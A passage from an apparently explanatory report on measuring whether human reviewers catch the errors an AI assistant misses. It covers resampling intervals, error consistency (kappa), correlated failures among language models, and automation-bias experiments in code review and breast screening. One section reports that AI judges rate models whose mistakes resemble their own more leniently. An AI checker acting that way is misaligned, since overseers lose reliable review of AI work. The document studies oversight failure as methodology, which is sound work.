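Misses in the same document can also be correlated, because a reviewer who runs out of time or misunderstands a paper's method may miss several errors at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in tests that ask language models many questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, the standard error roughly tripled when Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a planted-error study, that means reporting the number of documents and reviewers as well as the number of errors.

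One way to calculate a realistic interval is to resample whole documents. If the study has 50 documents, a program draws 50 from them at random, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. It keeps every error and judgement in the documents it draws, and calculates the conditional miss rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval can be much wider than Wilson's. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, resampled whole groups of related trials, and the intervals were typically about four times as wide as Wilson's. Resampling can also give intervals for error consistency, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows.

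The same method works for the reliance effect if the program calculates the difference between the arms within each resample. Hard errors raise the miss rate in both arms, and much of the variation they cause cancels out in the difference.

Resampling documents doesn't allow for the choice of reviewers, who may each have judged every document. If a study has only five reviewers and one is careless, that person affects the result in every resample. A statistical model can allow for both:

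*log-odds that a reviewer misses an error = baseline + effect of the assistant missing it + reviewer's tendency to miss + error's difficulty*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a miss to the chance of a catch. The model estimates how much reviewers and errors vary, and the interval widens when there are few of either. Experimenters can add a term for the document. To get the conditional miss rate, they average the model's predicted chances of a miss over reviewers and errors, because the chance of missing a typical error generally differs from the average chance.

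This kind of model is most useful in small studies. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that the usual correction for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals that matched their stated confidence level at every size they tried.

### When a cell is empty

Suppose the reviewer catches all 20 errors that the assistant missed. The estimated conditional miss rate is 0%, but the true rate could be much higher. If it were 14%, the reviewer would still have about a 5% chance (0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times) of catching all 20. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is therefore about 14%. For *n* errors and no misses, the general formula is:

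*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For larger samples, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation. Lijo uses the same formula to work out when someone could safely stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show that the rate is that low, a person would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

To show that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of the errors its assistant misses, a company would need to test them on 59 such errors, and they would have to catch every one. If the assistant misses 5% of errors, the company would have to plant about 1,180 to get 59 that the assistant misses.

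The formula assumes independent judgements. Five reviewers who each catch the same four errors also produce 20 catches and no misses, but if they always agree, there are only four independent results and the upper limit is 53%. For this reason, Kwon refused to use such a limit for the AI reviewer's false claims. An automatic judge had found none among 178 claims, which would put the limit at about 2%, but many of the claims came from the same files.

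In two-stage sampling, an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a large number of missed errors. If the reviewers had missed none of the 100 caught errors they saw, the weighted estimate would have been zero (19 × 0), but they could still have missed more than 50 if they had seen all 1,900.

If the assistant misses nothing, as happened with Zietsman's textbook bugs, the experimenters can't calculate a conditional miss rate, but they can still estimate an upper limit for the joint miss rate. For example, if the assistant catches all 200 planted errors, its miss rate is probably below 1.5%, and the joint miss rate can't be higher than the assistant's.

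### Rates for each kind of error

Reviewers may be good at catching some kinds of error that the assistant misses and bad at others, so a single rate can be misleading. But dividing the errors by kind leaves very few of each. Litvak, for example, spread 100 errors over 62 categories, and the best system missed only 29 of the errors.

Suppose the 40 errors that the assistant missed include eight omissions and eight calculation errors, and the reviewer misses all eight omissions and four of the calculation errors. The rates are 100% and 50%, but their Wilson intervals, 68% to 100% and 22% to 78%, overlap. Experimenters should print the counts, "8 of 8" and "4 of 8", next to the rates and intervals so that readers don't mistake 100% for a well-established figure. Choosing a few broad kinds of error before the review starts also helps, because someone who compares many kinds afterwards will probably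 find a striking difference by chance. Kwon's p-value of 0.017 rose to 0.068 after a correction for four comparisons, even without the correction for repeated reviews.

When a kind has only two or three errors, a better estimate usually lies between its own rate and the overall one. A simple way to calculate it is to add some imaginary errors that the reviewer misses at the overall rate. With an overall rate of 70% and ten imaginary errors, seven of them missed, a kind where the reviewer missed both of two real errors gets an estimate of 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. The omissions, where the reviewer missed all eight, get 15 ÷ 18, or 83%, because with more real errors the imaginary ones change the estimate less. Ten is an arbitrary choice here, but a model with a term for the kind of error can use how much the kinds differ in the data to estimate how far to move each rate toward the overall one.

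Adjusted figures are better used to guide decisions than to replace the observed ones. Tang and colleagues make a similar adjustment to the error rates from their pilot sample, adding half an error and one patient to each group so that the estimated variation isn't zero in a group with no observed errors. They use the adjusted rates only to decide which groups to sample more heavily, and calculate their final results from the actual counts.

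## Measuring whether misses coincide beyond chance

A reviewer who misses 70% of all errors, whatever the assistant does, would also miss 70% of the errors the assistant missed. A conditional miss rate of 70% therefore doesn't prove that the two tend to miss the same errors. To find out whether misses coincide more often than by chance, experimenters have to compare the whole table with the one that two independent checkers would produce.

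Raw agreement, the share of errors that two checkers either both catch or both miss, is high for any two accurate checkers. If each catches 95% of errors and they miss errors independently, they agree on 90.5%, almost always because both are right. Two independent checkers who each catch half of the errors agree on only 50%. Athreya and Malladi (2026) use the 95% example in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a comparison of people and AI models on image tasks, to show that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

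### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure that corrects for this, called *error consistency*, to test whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. The measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which psychologists often use to measure agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong.

In the 200-error example, the assistant and the reviewer both caught 128 errors and both missed 28, so their observed agreement is 156 ÷ 200, or 0.78. The assistant caught 80% of the errors and the reviewer 70%. If they had worked independently, both would have caught 56% and both would have missed 6%, so the expected agreement is 0.62. They therefore agreed on 0.16 more than expected. The most they could have exceeded it by is 0.38, if they had agreed on every error. Error consistency is the first of these numbers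 divided by the second:

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

Here κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.38, or 0.42. A κ of 0 means the checkers agree as often as independent checkers would, 1 means they catch and miss exactly the same errors, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance.

The excess of 0.16 is twice the covariance of 0.08 that raised the joint miss rate from 6% to 14%. Since each checker's total number of misses is fixed, the covariance must add the same amount to the share of errors that both catch. The formula can therefore also be written as:

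*κ = 2 × covariance ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

This version is useful when several reviewers check each error, because it can use the share who missed it in place of a single result. Athreya and Malladi scored 45 AI models this way against ten people. Averaging ten separate κ values instead, one per person, never changed a model's score by more than 0.013.

If the reviewers didn't see the assistant's output, κ reflects only that some errors are hard for both to catch. If they did see it, κ also reflects their reliance on it. In Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up study of cancer screening, the miss rates imply a κ of about 0.26 between the software and readers who didn't see its marks, and 0.37 for readers who did.

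### How accuracy limits the score

Suppose the developers improve the assistant so that it misses only 20 of the 200 errors. The reviewer still misses 60, including all 20 that the assistant missed:

| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant catches it** | 140 | 40 |
| **Assistant misses it** | 0 | 20 |

The joint miss rate has fallen from 14% to 10%, but the conditional miss rate is now 100%, so the reviewer catches none of the errors that the assistant misses. A company that tracked only κ would not notice this, because κ has hardly changed. The observed agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement is 0.66, so κ is 0.14 ÷ 0.34, or 0.41.

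This is because κ counts the 40 errors that only the reviewer missed as disagreements. Some disagreement is unavoidable when one checker misses 60 errors and the other misses 20. Geirhos and colleagues show that the observed agreement can't be higher than 1 minus the difference between the two catch rates. With catch rates of 90% and 70%, that limit is 0.80, so κ can't exceed 0.41. With the original assistant, κ could have been anywhere from −0.32 to 0.74.

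κ is uninformative when either checker is perfect. Klein and colleagues prove that if only one is perfect, κ is 0 however well or badly the other does. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Klein and colleagues also offer a way to interpret κ. Imagine that the reviewer copies the assistant's result on some share of the errors and works independently on the rest. The share copied turns out to equal Strigini and colleagues' *t*, the difference between the reviewer's two miss rates. In these terms:

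*κ = t × a factor that depends on the two accuracies*

With the original assistant, *t* is 0.50 and the factor is 0.84. With the improved one, *t* rises to 0.78, but the factor falls to 0.53, which cancels out the increase. The reviewer in this example never saw the assistant's output, so "copying" is only a mathematical description.

The factor is 1 if the assistant misses exactly half of the errors, which can make κ misleading after two-stage sampling. In the earlier example of that method, the reviewers missed 60 of 100 errors that the assistant had missed and 15 of 100 that it had caught. κ is 0.45 within that sample but only 0.21 after weighting the results to represent all 2,000 planted errors, although the reviewers and their decisions are the same. Experimenters who use two-stage sampling should therefore say whether they are reporting the sample κ or the weighted κ.

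### Other measures of overlap

Statisticians have several other ways to summarise a table of this kind, and they give quite different impressions of the two assistants:

| Measure | Original assistant | Improved assistant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional miss rate** | 70% | 100% | How often does the reviewer miss what the assistant missed? |
| **Error consistency (κ)** | 0.42 | 0.41 | How far do the two checkers' results match beyond chance? |
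| **Phi coefficient** | 0.44 | 0.51 | How strongly do the two checkers' results correlate? |
| **Ratio of conditional rates** | 3.5 | 4.5 | How many times as likely is the reviewer to miss an error if the assistant missed it? |
| **Odds ratio** | 9.3 | Infinite | By what factor do the odds of a reviewer's miss rise if the assistant missed the error? |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. Its maximum is below 1 when the accuracies differ, and the improved assistant's 0.51 is at that maximum.

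The ratio of conditional rates is the easiest to explain to a manager. With the original assistant, the reviewer missed 70% of the errors that the assistant missed and 20% of those it caught, so the ratio is 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5. But the ratio depends on whether you count misses or catches. The reviewer caught 80% of the errors that the assistant caught and 30% of those it missed, which gives a ratio of 2.7.

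Unequal accuracies put no ceiling on the odds ratio, so it is a better choice than κ for comparing assistants of different quality. For errors that the original assistant missed, the reviewer's odds of a miss were 28 to 12, and for the rest they were 32 to 128. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 9.3. Using the odds of a catch instead would give the reciprocal. A log-odds model estimates the logarithm of this ratio as the effect of the assistant missing an error. The disadvantage of the odds ratio is that it becomes infinite when a cell is empty. A common remedy is to add half an error to every cell, which for the improved assistant gives an odds ratio of about 142, with a 95% interval from 8 to 2,400.

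All of these measures except the conditional miss rate change if the experimenters add errors so easy that both checkers catch them all. If they add 800 such errors to the original 200, the conditional miss rate is still 70%, but κ rises from 0.42 to 0.54, the ratio of conditional rates from 3.5 to 21, and the odds ratio from 9.3 to 68. These measures rise even though neither checker has changed, because a miss by the assistant is now a better sign that an error is one of the few difficult ones.

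One way to limit this effect is to leave out the items that both checkers get right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of language models, dividing the number of cases in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the 200-error example, a similar calculation gives 28 ÷ 72, or 39%, with or without the 800 easy errors. But this figure still needs a correction for chance, and the overlap expected by chance depends on how many easy errors there are.

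To determine whether the reviewer is a working safeguard, experimenters should report the conditional miss rate first. A measure of overlap is useful for explaining that rate but can't replace it.

### How precisely a study can measure overlap

With 200 errors, the 95% interval for a κ of 0.42 runs from about 0.28 to 0.56. The formula Cohen originally published gives 0.27 to 0.57. Geirhos and colleagues warn that later statisticians showed this formula to be wrong, although many publications still use it. The difference is small here but can be larger for other tables.

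Researchers have often published κ values without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues used resampling to calculate them for two well-known rankings of image-recognition networks. The finding that people agree more with each other than with the networks held up, but many differences between networks did not. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, any of the top ten could have been the second most consistent with people.

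In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the uncertainty interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks that earlier research had reported. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per checker and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. When checkers are almost always right, the intervals are wider, and in small samples the estimates also tend to be too low.

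Whether 1,000 trials are feasible depends on how long each review takes. The radiologists in Reed and colleagues' studies spent less than 20 seconds on each normal chest X-ray, so one person could read 1,000 in about five hours. But a programmer working at the speed of OpenAI's contractors would need more than 800 hours to check 1,000 programs. Ten programmers could split the programs, 100 each, but then no two would check the same errors, so the experimenters couldn't measure how well the programmers agree.

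The advice about accuracy is also hard to follow. If a good assistant catches 95% of realistic errors, the experimenters can lower that rate to 75% only by planting harder errors, which makes the mix of errors less realistic.

Showing that misses coincide beyond chance takes far fewer errors than measuring by how much. Suppose a study has 40 errors, of which the assistant misses 8, the reviewer misses 12, and both miss 6. If the two were independent, they would share six or more misses only about once in 200 such studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval for κ runs from 0.17 to 0.78, which could mean a slight overlap or a very strong one. When reviewers are scarce experts, a study can usually establish that the overlap exists but not how large it is. (Both calculations assume independent errors.)

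### What counts as a high score

It's hard to judge whether a κ of 0.42 is high without a comparison. A useful one is the κ between two people who check the same items separately. This is a better standard than perfect agreement, because people make random slips that no other checker would share. In a review, the realistic alternative to an assistant is often a second human reviewer. If the assistant is about as accurate as that reviewer and has a lower κ with the first reviewer, using the assistant will leave fewer joint misses.

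Most of the available figures come from image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues showed ten people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 kinds of object. Athreya and Malladi reused the silhouettes from that research to test newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark with 17 kinds of altered image. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six new distortions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

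| | Images | κ between two people | κ between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geirhos and colleagues** | Shape of one object, texture of another | 0.33 | 0.07–0.08 |
| **Wolff and colleagues** | 17 kinds of alteration | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
| **Athreya and Malladi** | Silhouettes | 0.49 | 0.17–0.59 |
| **Li and colleagues** | Six new distortions | Not compared here | 0–0.4 |

The figures for two people are averages, and individual pairs vary widely, from 0.15 to 0.81 in Athreya and Malladi's data. A study with only two reviewers could therefore end up with a very unusual pair as its standard.

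In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, κ between people and models was very low partly because a large difference in catch rates limits how high κ can be. People named the right shape in about 78% of these pictures, while ResNet-50, a standard network, did so in only 18%. κ therefore could not have been much higher than 0.12, and the network's 0.07 was more than half of that maximum. Klein and colleagues make the same general criticism of comparing checkers whose accuracies differ greatly.

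The opposite problem arises when a model becomes more accurate than people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ a model could reach with the people in their benchmark was 0.67, at an accuracy of 67%. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ must approach 0. They also found that blurring the images lowered one model's accuracy from 78% to 72% but raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.37. So even when a very accurate assistant has a low κ, people might still miss every error that it misses.

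It is unclear how closely the best models now match people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, concluded that no model they tested came close to the agreement between people. But they tested older kinds of network, and four of the newer models in Athreya and Malladi's study were at least as consistent with people as people were with each other. The most consistent was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.59. Its successors, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, scored 0.33 and 0.39, but the study used just 80 silhouettes, so the order of the models could easily be due to chance.

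Agreement between people also depends on how hard the items are. Xu and colleagues found that agreement was much lower on images so distorted that people were practically guessing. They therefore divide each model's score by the score for two people on the same images. Experimenters can do the same with planted errors if at least two reviewers in the alone arm check the same errors. For example, if two reviewers have a κ of 0.60 with each other and 0.42 with the assistant, the ratio is 0.7.

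### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Many companies now use one AI model to check another's work, so it matters whether the models miss the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted error consistency to study this. On a multiple-choice question, the original measure, κ, counts two models as agreeing if both are wrong, even when they choose different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident each model was. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, κ treats the first as right and the second as wrong, although the probabilities are almost identical.

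Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same formula as κ but calculates both kinds of agreement from the models' probabilities. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. For the expected agreement, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If every question has *k* options, then:

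*expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)*

The last part assumes that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the same as κ when there are only two possible results and no probabilities. A planted error is either caught or missed, so CAPA can differ from κ here only if the experimenters can estimate probabilities, for example by running the assistant many times.

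Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two large sets of questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the researchers don't know the main cause. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore be too lenient towards code written by a similar model.

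Other researchers have found similar patterns with different measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and also found more overlap among accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 difficult science questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance.

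These results concern pairs of models, so they don't settle whether models are also becoming more likely to miss what people miss. The evidence from image recognition is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, less consistent on ordinary photographs, and no different on two other kinds of picture. Li and colleagues' best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, but their κ with people was at most 0.4.

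There is some evidence that people and language models fail in similar ways on reasoning problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems and found that this often made both people and models fail. For example, both could work out when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but did poorly when the soup was on a table and the right answer was "colder". *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers into categories and found broadly similar proportions for people and models. But omissions could make up a third of the errors a programmer misses and a third of those an AI assistant misses, without the two missing any of the same omissions. To find out whether their misses coincide, researchers have to compare individual errors, using reviewers who haven't seen the assistant's output.

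## What experiments with human reviewers have found

Few published experiments report how often reviewers miss what an assistant has missed. Several report enough other figures to estimate it, though some of the estimates are very rough.

### Developers who started from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs, but nothing as obvious as a crash. The researchers then had 29 developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, review the programs under three conditions. In the first, developers worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue; the researchers had prepared this review themselves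 but presented it as an AI's work. Each condition produced 24 reviews of the same programs.

GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, and so did developers who worked alone. If the assisted developers kept every planted issue that GPT-4 had named, they found only 8 of the 58 percentage points that it had missed:

*(50 − 42) ÷ (100 − 42) = 0.14*

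That is about one in seven, for a conditional miss rate of about 86%.

This calculation is rough, partly because it subtracts a mean from a median and partly because the developers kept, on average, only 7.1 of the 8.8 issues, planted or not, in a GPT-4 review. If they dropped planted issues at the same rate, they must have found about 28% of the ones GPT-4 missed, which makes the conditional miss rate 72%. The true rate is probably higher, since developers who received the complete review kept nearly all the planted issues in it.

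The issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder to find. Developers working alone found half of all the planted issues, but the published averages don't show how many of those GPT-4 had missed. If they found everything that GPT-4 caught, they too found only one in seven of the issues it missed, and there was no reliance effect. If the missed issues were no harder for them than the others, they found half of the missed issues, and the reliance effect was about 36 percentage points.

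Tufano and colleagues believe that the automated reviews biased the developers. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Comments also varied more among the developers who worked alone. On one program, three of them raised eight issues in places that the other two had not mentioned, while three developers who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted comments.

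But the assisted developers still searched for issues themselves. Their final reviews contained 11.8 issues on average, about 4.7 of which they had found on their own, compared with 7.7 for developers working without assistance. Many of the extra issues in the assisted reviews were minor, and two outside developers rated the ones GPT-4 had suggested as less serious, on average, than the planted ones.

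The experiment was also too small to settle whether GPT-4 helped overall. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost the same with and without GPT-4, but the margin of error runs from about half to twice the odds without it. GPT-4 is also old now, and a current assistant would probably miss fewer of these issues. But the conditional miss rate can rise when an assistant improves, as Strigini and colleagues' model of cancer screening showed.

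### Cancers and fractures that an AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers missed what an AI had missed, with and without its output. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with prompts from Lunit, a commercial AI system. Lunit had missed the cancer in 14 cases. These were natural errors, which the researchers could identify because they knew from later tests or follow-up which women had cancer.

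The readers missed a median of 29% of the 14 cancers without AI and 61% with it, which suggests a reliance effect of about 32 points. With so few cancers, the interval around 61% is wide, about 42% to 77% if ρ, the similarity between judgements of the same cancer, is 0.5. The 61% happens to match the rate that Alberdi and colleagues found with much older software.

Reliance may not explain the whole increase. The set also included 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. The readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of them without AI and 39% with it. If they had simply followed the AI, that figure should have fallen. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers too. Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

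The AI's low scores may instead have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three places, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, compared with two when they used AI.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This difference seems too small to explain a rise of 32 percentage points in the miss rate, so the readers may have looked at some of these cancers and decided they were harmless.

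An experiment on broken bones seems more encouraging, because most of the fractures that an AI tool missed were not especially hard for specialists to find. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, asked seven radiologists to find fractures in X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. The radiologists worked first without AI and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial tool. The tool missed 80 of the 206 fractures, but at least five of the seven radiologists had found 52 of those 80.

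However, the radiologists found those 52 fractures in the round without AI, so this figure doesn't show how many they caught when they could see the tool's output. Other counts in the paper can be used to estimate their miss rate without AI. Of the 52 fractures, 16 were found by five radiologists, 20 by six, and 16 by all seven, for a total of 312 catches. At most four radiologists found each of the other 28 fractures, which adds between 0 and 112 catches. The radiologists therefore made between 312 and 424 of 560 possible catches (80 fractures × 7 radiologists), a miss rate of between 24% and 44%.

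In the second round, radiologists each withdrew an average of 16.3 correct finds that the tool had missed, and added 6.7 fractures that neither had found before. This was a net loss of 9.6 out of 80 fractures, or 12 percentage points. The conditional miss rate with AI, meaning the share of the tool's missed fractures that radiologists also missed, was therefore between 36% and 56%.

With the AI tool, the radiologists' average number of false alarms fell from 58.6 to 36.4, and they correctly classified 90.7% of the examinations, compared with 83.4% without it. Pauling and colleagues conclude that AI assistance improves fracture detection in these children. But the radiologists missed more individual fractures with the tool, an average of 47.1, compared with 41.4 without it. A hospital that looked only at accuracy per examination would not notice this increase.

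The reliance effect was smaller than in Taib and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the radiologists specialised in children's X-rays. Pauling and colleagues suggest that such specialists may be more confident than other doctors about overruling an AI. As in the mammography experiment, however, the round without AI always came first.

### An average that hid help and harm

Average results can also hide differences between reviewers. In the British trial of ImageChecker, the software's marks on mammograms made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* to find out whether the software had helped some readers and hindered others.

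They used the readings without marks to score each reader's skill and each cancer's difficulty. A reader's skill was the share of cancers that the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women that the reader recalled. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the marks changed a reader's chance of catching a cancer, depending on the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty.

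The software's marks raised the catch rate by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder ones. A hospital that relied on the overall average would have concluded that the software was harmless and missed the decline among its best readers.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that results varied. It comes from 89 readings by six people, who made about 13 fewer catches with the marks, a drop of 14.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without the marks, so some of them may have been lucky in that session and would have done worse the next time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because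 skill scores and catch rates were not significantly correlated.

The study doesn't yield a conditional miss rate, because it groups the cancers by difficulty for people and not by whether the software missed them. When the researchers looked only at cancers that the software had marked incorrectly, they found no significant effect on the best readers. But the miss rates without the marks are good evidence of shared difficulty:

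| | Missed among 45 easier cancers | Missed among 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| **Six most skilled readers** | 8% | 60% |
| **Other 44 readers** | 10% | 71% |
| **Software alone** | 18% | 73% |

The software was least useful for the cancers that readers found hardest to detect. Even the best readers missed most of the 15 harder cancers, and the software missed 11 of them.

### Missed errors and wrong suggestions

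Many experiments cited as evidence about AI oversight study wrong suggestions rather than missed errors. A developer can reject a false bug report by checking the line of code it identifies, but has no particular line to check when the assistant overlooks a bug. A reviewer who is good at rejecting wrong claims may therefore be poor at finding what the assistant missed.

When an assistant misses an error, it can either give no message or wrongly suggest that there is no error. Patterson and Kunar tested both cases in the four experiments of *The message matters*, in which 152 students searched mammograms for planted cancers. Each student saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software gave a warning for 20 of the cancers. For the other ten, it gave no message in two of the experiments and wrongly stated that a cancer was absent or not likely in the other two.

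The students generally missed more cancers without a warning, and the gap was larger when the software gave a verdict on every image. Overall, they missed the fewest cancers when the message "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. For a code-review assistant, this is a reason not to post "no issues found" on every change it passes.

Patterson and Kunar measured a conditional miss rate for each version of the software, but no students worked without the software, so they couldn't isolate the effect of relying on it. One result they couldn't explain also calls for caution. When the warning read "Cancer Likely" and the other images had no message, students missed more of the cancers with a warning than of those without one.

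*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a well-known experiment on wrong suggestions by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

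Very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 54.5% of the time when the AI's suggested rating was wrong. This resembles a conditional miss rate, but it includes ratings that were too high as well as too low, so it doesn't measure how often they overlooked cancers. It also doesn't measure a reliance effect, because every rating came with an AI suggestion and there were no unaided ratings for comparison. The AI's 12 errors in 40 suggestions were far more than a deployed system would make, as Sánchez points out, and the radiologists' decisions had no consequences for patients.

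Experience may protect reviewers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. This is weak evidence, because there were apparently only three readers at each level of experience. Taib and colleagues' readers were also very experienced, yet they missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. An expert can examine a mark the AI has made and recognise it as harmless, but when the AI misses a cancer there is no mark to examine.

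Physicians trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

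### The effort of correcting an AI, and its reputation

A reviewer may also accept a wrong suggestion because rejecting it takes more work. Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 participants, who checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and either accepted each one or flagged it as wrong. Those who also had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values.

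Some reviewers may have noticed an error and let it pass to avoid the extra step, or they may have checked less carefully from the start. The experiment doesn't show which happened, but the wrong value gets through either way. A planted-error study could therefore overestimate the miss rate if it requires reviewers to fix errors that they would only report at work.

*Bias in the Loop* also found that a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong. That is mildly reassuring for experimenters who use two-stage sampling, which makes an assistant look worse than it is, although three early errors are a much weaker signal than a long run of them. The best predictor of performance was the participants' attitude towards AI. Sceptics caught more of its errors than people who favoured automation. An experimenter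 who recruits only AI enthusiasts might therefore find an unusually high miss rate.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked whether experts defer more to an AI than to a colleague. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers took part. They saw a student's work with a grade that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that an AI had given the grade and others that a person had. The teachers could then revise the grade.

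When the original grade was too harsh, the teachers' revised grades were 22% further from the correct one if they believed the original came from an AI. When the original was too lenient, labelling it as an AI's grade made no significant difference. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh grade from an AI.

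The result for lenient grades is the closer parallel to a missed error, because an assistant that overlooks a bug has been too lenient. It provides no evidence that people are more reluctant to correct such grades when they come from an AI rather than a colleague. The parallel is loose, however, because even a lenient grade is an explicit suggestion. Goulas and colleagues also measured how far the revised grades were from the correct one, not how many teachers noticed the mistake, so their results don't provide a miss rate.

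### Second readers who overruled the AI

At least one experiment found that people corrected an AI more readily than a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied screening in which one reader marks a mammogram and a second makes the final decision. The first reader was either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists were the second readers and judged mammograms from 220 women. The study randomized which first reader's marks they saw for each woman and whether they knew if those marks came from an AI.

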